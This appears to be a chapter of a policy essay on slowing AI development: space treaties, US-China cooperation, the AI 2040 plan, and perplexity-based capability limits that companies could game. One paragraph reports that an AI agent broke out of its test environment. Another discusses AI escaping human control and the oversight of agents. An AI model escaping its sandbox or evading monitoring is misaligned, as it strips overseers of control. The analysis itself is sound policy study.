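Agreements about space are meant to set rules before anyone is able to break them. MacAskill warns that a country or company with a temporary technical lead could claim resources in the Solar System and then outgrow everyone else without attacking them. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. The first division of the stars beyond the Solar System could last for a very long time.

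He would like to delay large-scale mining and settlement in space. Governments could ban certain claims outright, require other countries' approval, or begin with a non-binding agreement like the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration. The limits could also take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or when the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's.

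The second trigger would leave little time. If the space economy doubled every year and Earth's stayed the same size, the space economy would grow from 1% to 100% of the size of Earth's in less than seven years. If it doubled every six months, it would take just over three. Governments would need to agree on the details beforehand.

Small changes to legal wording now could matter a great deal later. The Outer Space Treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the Solar System hold vastly more resources than the Moon. MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws that allows travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or only for science. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance because the people who negotiate space law consider rapid settlement extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years, which is also why they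 don't discuss it seriously. The United States also has a very permissive policy on private mining in space.

This kind of restraint would require almost no sacrifice today and would not affect medical research, but it would be hard to enforce. Other countries could see a large launch, but they might be unable to stop a probe already travelling at close to the speed of light. The agreement would have to deter the launch itself, so it would work best while several countries were still strong enough to punish a violation.

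### Slowing an intelligence explosion

Limits on use may not be enough if too many new dangers arrive together. A slower intelligence explosion would delay many important decisions at once and give people more time for each. This responds to the claim that governments and companies will use new abilities before anyone has made rules for them.

MacAskill gives two reasons for pessimism. The first is that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating even though both would be better off cooperating. If the United States slowed down, China could speed up, and progress might be so fast that a cheater could overtake its rival before the rival noticed. The second is that laws against improving software are hard to enforce, and better software alone might massively increase AI's abilities.

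He also gives reasons for optimism. Leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on a new world order, and an economy that doubled every six months would be very destabilising for them. Spies would also make it hard to keep a project secret for long, so each country could respond when the other cheated. Cooperation is much easier when the same countries face the choice repeatedly.

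In an invented example, two countries each gain 3 a year while both go slowly and 1 a year while both race. A country that cheats gains 5 in the first year, and then the other finds out and both race. Each year, there is a 90% chance that the situation continues for another year. Going slowly is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, while cheating is worth 5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14.

Cheating becomes more attractive if a year of secret progress could bring permanent dominance. If dominance would be worth 100, a country gains by cheating once its chance of achieving it exceeds about 19%. Faster detection reduces this chance and faster progress increases it, so an agreement that would hold at today's pace might fail during an intelligence explosion.

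One of MacAskill's plans requires no agreement. The United States would build a large lead through investment, strong security, chip export controls, and visas for Chinese AI researchers. It could then slow down at the crucial time without falling behind. It could do this by not pooling its AI companies' computing power, since pooling would quickly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. It could also require people to keep making important decisions in AI research.

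The leader in AI development can slow down for only a limited time before a rival catches up. If the leader is six months ahead and halves its pace while its rival continues as before, the rival catches up in a year. The leader would need a five-year lead to go at half speed for ten years. The leading companies have recently been only months apart.

China might also agree to let the United States go first. In return, the United States would promise to share power and wealth and to respect China's sovereignty. Inspectors would track chips or AI researchers to check that both sides complied. MacAskill calls this "a hard ask". Another option is a single international project to build AGI. Including China looks politically impossible now, but he notes that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war, and that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late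 1970s.

Some rules that are well justified for other reasons would also slow AI development. Governments could require safety tests for any AI that companies use to develop more AI, or require companies to pay AI systems for their work. A country that adopted such rules alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

Chip factories and power stations are easier to regulate than software because other countries can see them and they take years to build. Countries could limit how many they build each year. The United States could start by making a pledge and keeping it, which would give China a reason to do the same. Such limits would slow the feedback loops that depend on new hardware, but the fastest loop, in software, could run on existing chips.

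### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The most detailed proposal for an international slowdown is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

The group expects AI companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years if nobody intervenes. Even if a company aligned it successfully, a tiny number of people would control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. The AI would present them with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. This is close to de facto lock-in, because these people could take over without having planned to, by choosing an option that looked sensible at the time.

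In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in about 2030. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all advance slowly until superintelligence arrives in 2040. The countries also deliberately enter what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on nuclear strategy in which they threaten to destroy a rival's AI hardware.

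This plan would slow AI down and prevent anyone from gaining a large lead. Public research is essential to both. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants companies to reveal everything except the models themselves, so that outsiders can check their work. Companies currently have good commercial reasons to refuse. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress, the company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but under the plan those developers are supposed to catch up.

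Public research could also help someone cheat. Suppose a country hides 2% of its chips, and published research makes algorithms 50 times as efficient. The hidden chips could then do as much as all of the country's chips could before. The plan also includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas. Keeping research secret would make cheating harder for outsiders, but the public would be unable to judge whether a company's systems were safe.

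The slowdown would not stop everything that worries Kulveit and colleagues. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people would therefore lose the influence that comes from their labour years before superintelligence arrived. They would have more time to replace it with legal rights or a share of the wealth, but the plan keeps options open only if they use that time.

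Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the scenario a wish list. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, that it assumes the government does what the group recommends. Writing a scenario in detail can reveal steps that don't fit together, and the group thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. But the scenario is not evidence that the two governments would sign the deal. Axios reports that the group recognises the obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Kokotajlo thinks a good policy is still worth recommending to people who probably won't listen.

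### Limits on capability

A less ambitious idea is for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise them only when safety has caught up. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

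Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

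OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model predicts more accurately and has a lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain value.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared limits and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and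 that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

Companies could also game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite. A less obvious version would also work. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one half to 999 letters out of 1,000, but a probability of e^−1000 to the remaining letter, a Z. Its perplexity is about 5.4 instead of 2, although it is just as useful. Auditors would notice this trick, but it may be unclear whether a subtler change to the training method counts as cheating.

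Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about "overhang", the build-up of unused progress, which Bostrom also warns could happen during a pause. A company that broke the limit, or reached the date when the limit loosened, could use all its new algorithms at once. At the rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for OpenAI, one year of unused progress would equal about seven years of progress at the earlier pace. Thieves could also steal the unused algorithms and give them to a company or country that ignored the limit.

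Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. They argue that overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that companies could release the overhang gradually or never. They think auditors would probably catch blatant cheating, and that companies could improve the standard over time. They would prefer a version that also limited progress in algorithms. They also think reinforcement learning alone may be able to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AI despite the limit.

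Perplexity does have an advantage over a cap on computing power, which is part of Aguirre's proposal for tool AI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap would miss those gains, while perplexity would reflect at least the ones in pretraining.

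Other measures could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Their presence would make secret violations harder, but they would need to be free to report what they found.

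Capability limits do more to prevent AI from escaping human control than to prevent people from using AI to entrench themselves in power. The lasting institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would need AI of only roughly human ability, so a ruler might be able to build one without breaking any limit on superintelligence. Such limits would need to come with safeguards against coups.

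### How slowing down could cause lock-in

Critics of a slowdown can also use the argument against separation. A slowdown is also a temporary measure that needs enforcement, and the people who control it may never want to give it up.

A slowdown could protect whoever is already ahead. Large companies can afford audits, licences and secure data centres, while newcomers may not be able to. Governments have a similar interest. MacAskill is optimistic partly because leaders already on top want to avoid disruption, but a slowdown would appeal to them for the same reason, since it would preserve their position. A ruler who survived the next decade because of a slowdown could use that time to install surveillance with the AI that was still legal.

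Advocates of slowing can reply that uncontrolled progress protects the leaders even more than a limit would. Followers can catch up with the leader under a common limit, but may fall further and further behind if progress accelerates. The AI Futures Project's plan would also help dozens of companies catch up. The reply is a good answer to worries about a limit on capability, as long as newcomers are allowed to reach the limit and the leader isn't storing up secret algorithms. It is much weaker if the rules restrict who may build AI at all, and it doesn't address rulers who use the delay to tighten their control at home.

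Enforcement is a bigger problem, and it grows the longer a slowdown lasts. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms halve that number every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. Inspectors who began with a few enormous data centres would end up searching offices and universities. An authority able to do this everywhere would resemble the strong world government that Hanson and Caplan fear, and it could justify its power by pointing to a real danger.

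The AI Futures Project would have countries deter one another instead of relying on a single enforcer. That removes one route to world government, but each government could still use the inspections against its own citizens. A false alarm could also lead one country to attack another's data centres. Slowing algorithmic progress would reduce the need for searches, but policing research would raise other problems.

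Slowing AI development only in democracies could let an autocracy take the lead. nonplus estimates that this is one of the two largest routes to control by fewer than 25 people. Because of this danger, MacAskill suggests speeding up AI in democracies by removing unnecessary regulation while keeping safety measures. He also suggests protecting models better against theft and arguing against huge American-owned data centres in autocratic countries. Some of these steps could make an arms race worse.

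But winning the race would not protect a democracy from its own leaders. The other of the two largest routes nonplus describes is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. MacAskill warns that a democratic country that came to dominate the world could well become autocratic once it no longer needed people to work or fight.

His warning also applies to his own plans for slowing down under a single leader or a single project. Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whom it should obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If superintelligence soon did more than 99% of the work in the economy, the board could become something like a world government without anybody having planned one. It would then be up to the board whether to give power back to others later.

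MacAskill prefers a leading country whose power is spread across several companies and which is strongly protected against a takeover, or a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a project that includes the whole world. Each arrangement makes a slowdown harder to manage. Several companies in one country may race each other, and members of a coalition may disagree about when to stop. A single project under a single command could slow down most easily, but it is also the most dangerous arrangement if the wrong person takes charge.

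Delay would also do harm that nobody can reverse. At the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, some 620 million people would die between 2030 and 2040. Superintelligence might not have saved most of them, and less capable AI would still improve medicine under the AI Futures Project's plan, but some people would lose any chance of a much longer life. Kokotajlo told Semafor, a news site, that the group isn't opposed to growth and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the benefits. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Even a moderate risk could justify delay, though, if delay would reduce it.

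A slowdown with an expiry date would partly address the worry that it might become permanent, because its supporters would have to keep justifying it. But companies would know when the race was due to restart and could save up algorithms until then, so lifting the limits gradually would be safer than ending them all on a fixed date. The objections are strongest against a slowdown by a single country or one run by a central authority. They are weaker against a slowdown that several powers verify together and must renew, but that is also the hardest kind to negotiate.

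| Proposal | Speed given up | Irreversible step it would prevent | Enforcement needed | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup safeguards | Almost none in research, some in military use | A small group seizing power with loyal AI | Audits, several suppliers, oversight by courts and legislature | Leaders refuse the rules or rewrite them |
| Laws that expire | None | Emergency powers or early rules becoming permanent | A legislature that can refuse renewal and make its refusal stick | Renewal becomes automatic, or a ruler ignores the date |
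| Restraint in space | Almost none now, much industrial growth later | First arrivals taking the Solar System or the stars | A treaty, with several countries able to punish violations | One country becomes strong enough to ignore it |
| Leader slows down alone | Some, for as long as the lead lasts | Hasty decisions during an intelligence explosion | Strong security and control over domestic companies | Rivals catch up, or the leader becomes an autocracy |
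| Caps on chips and power stations | A lot in hardware, little in software | An industrial explosion that leaves other countries behind | Mutual inspection of factories and power stations | Software improves fast enough without new hardware |
| AI Futures Project's plan | About ten years | Loss of control to AI, or to the few people who command it | Public research, verified limits and mutual deterrence | Governments never sign, or someone cheats in secret |
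| Common limits on capability | Depends on where the limits are | Building AI that people can't monitor | A shared test and an independent referee | Companies game the measure or improve AI in ways it misses |
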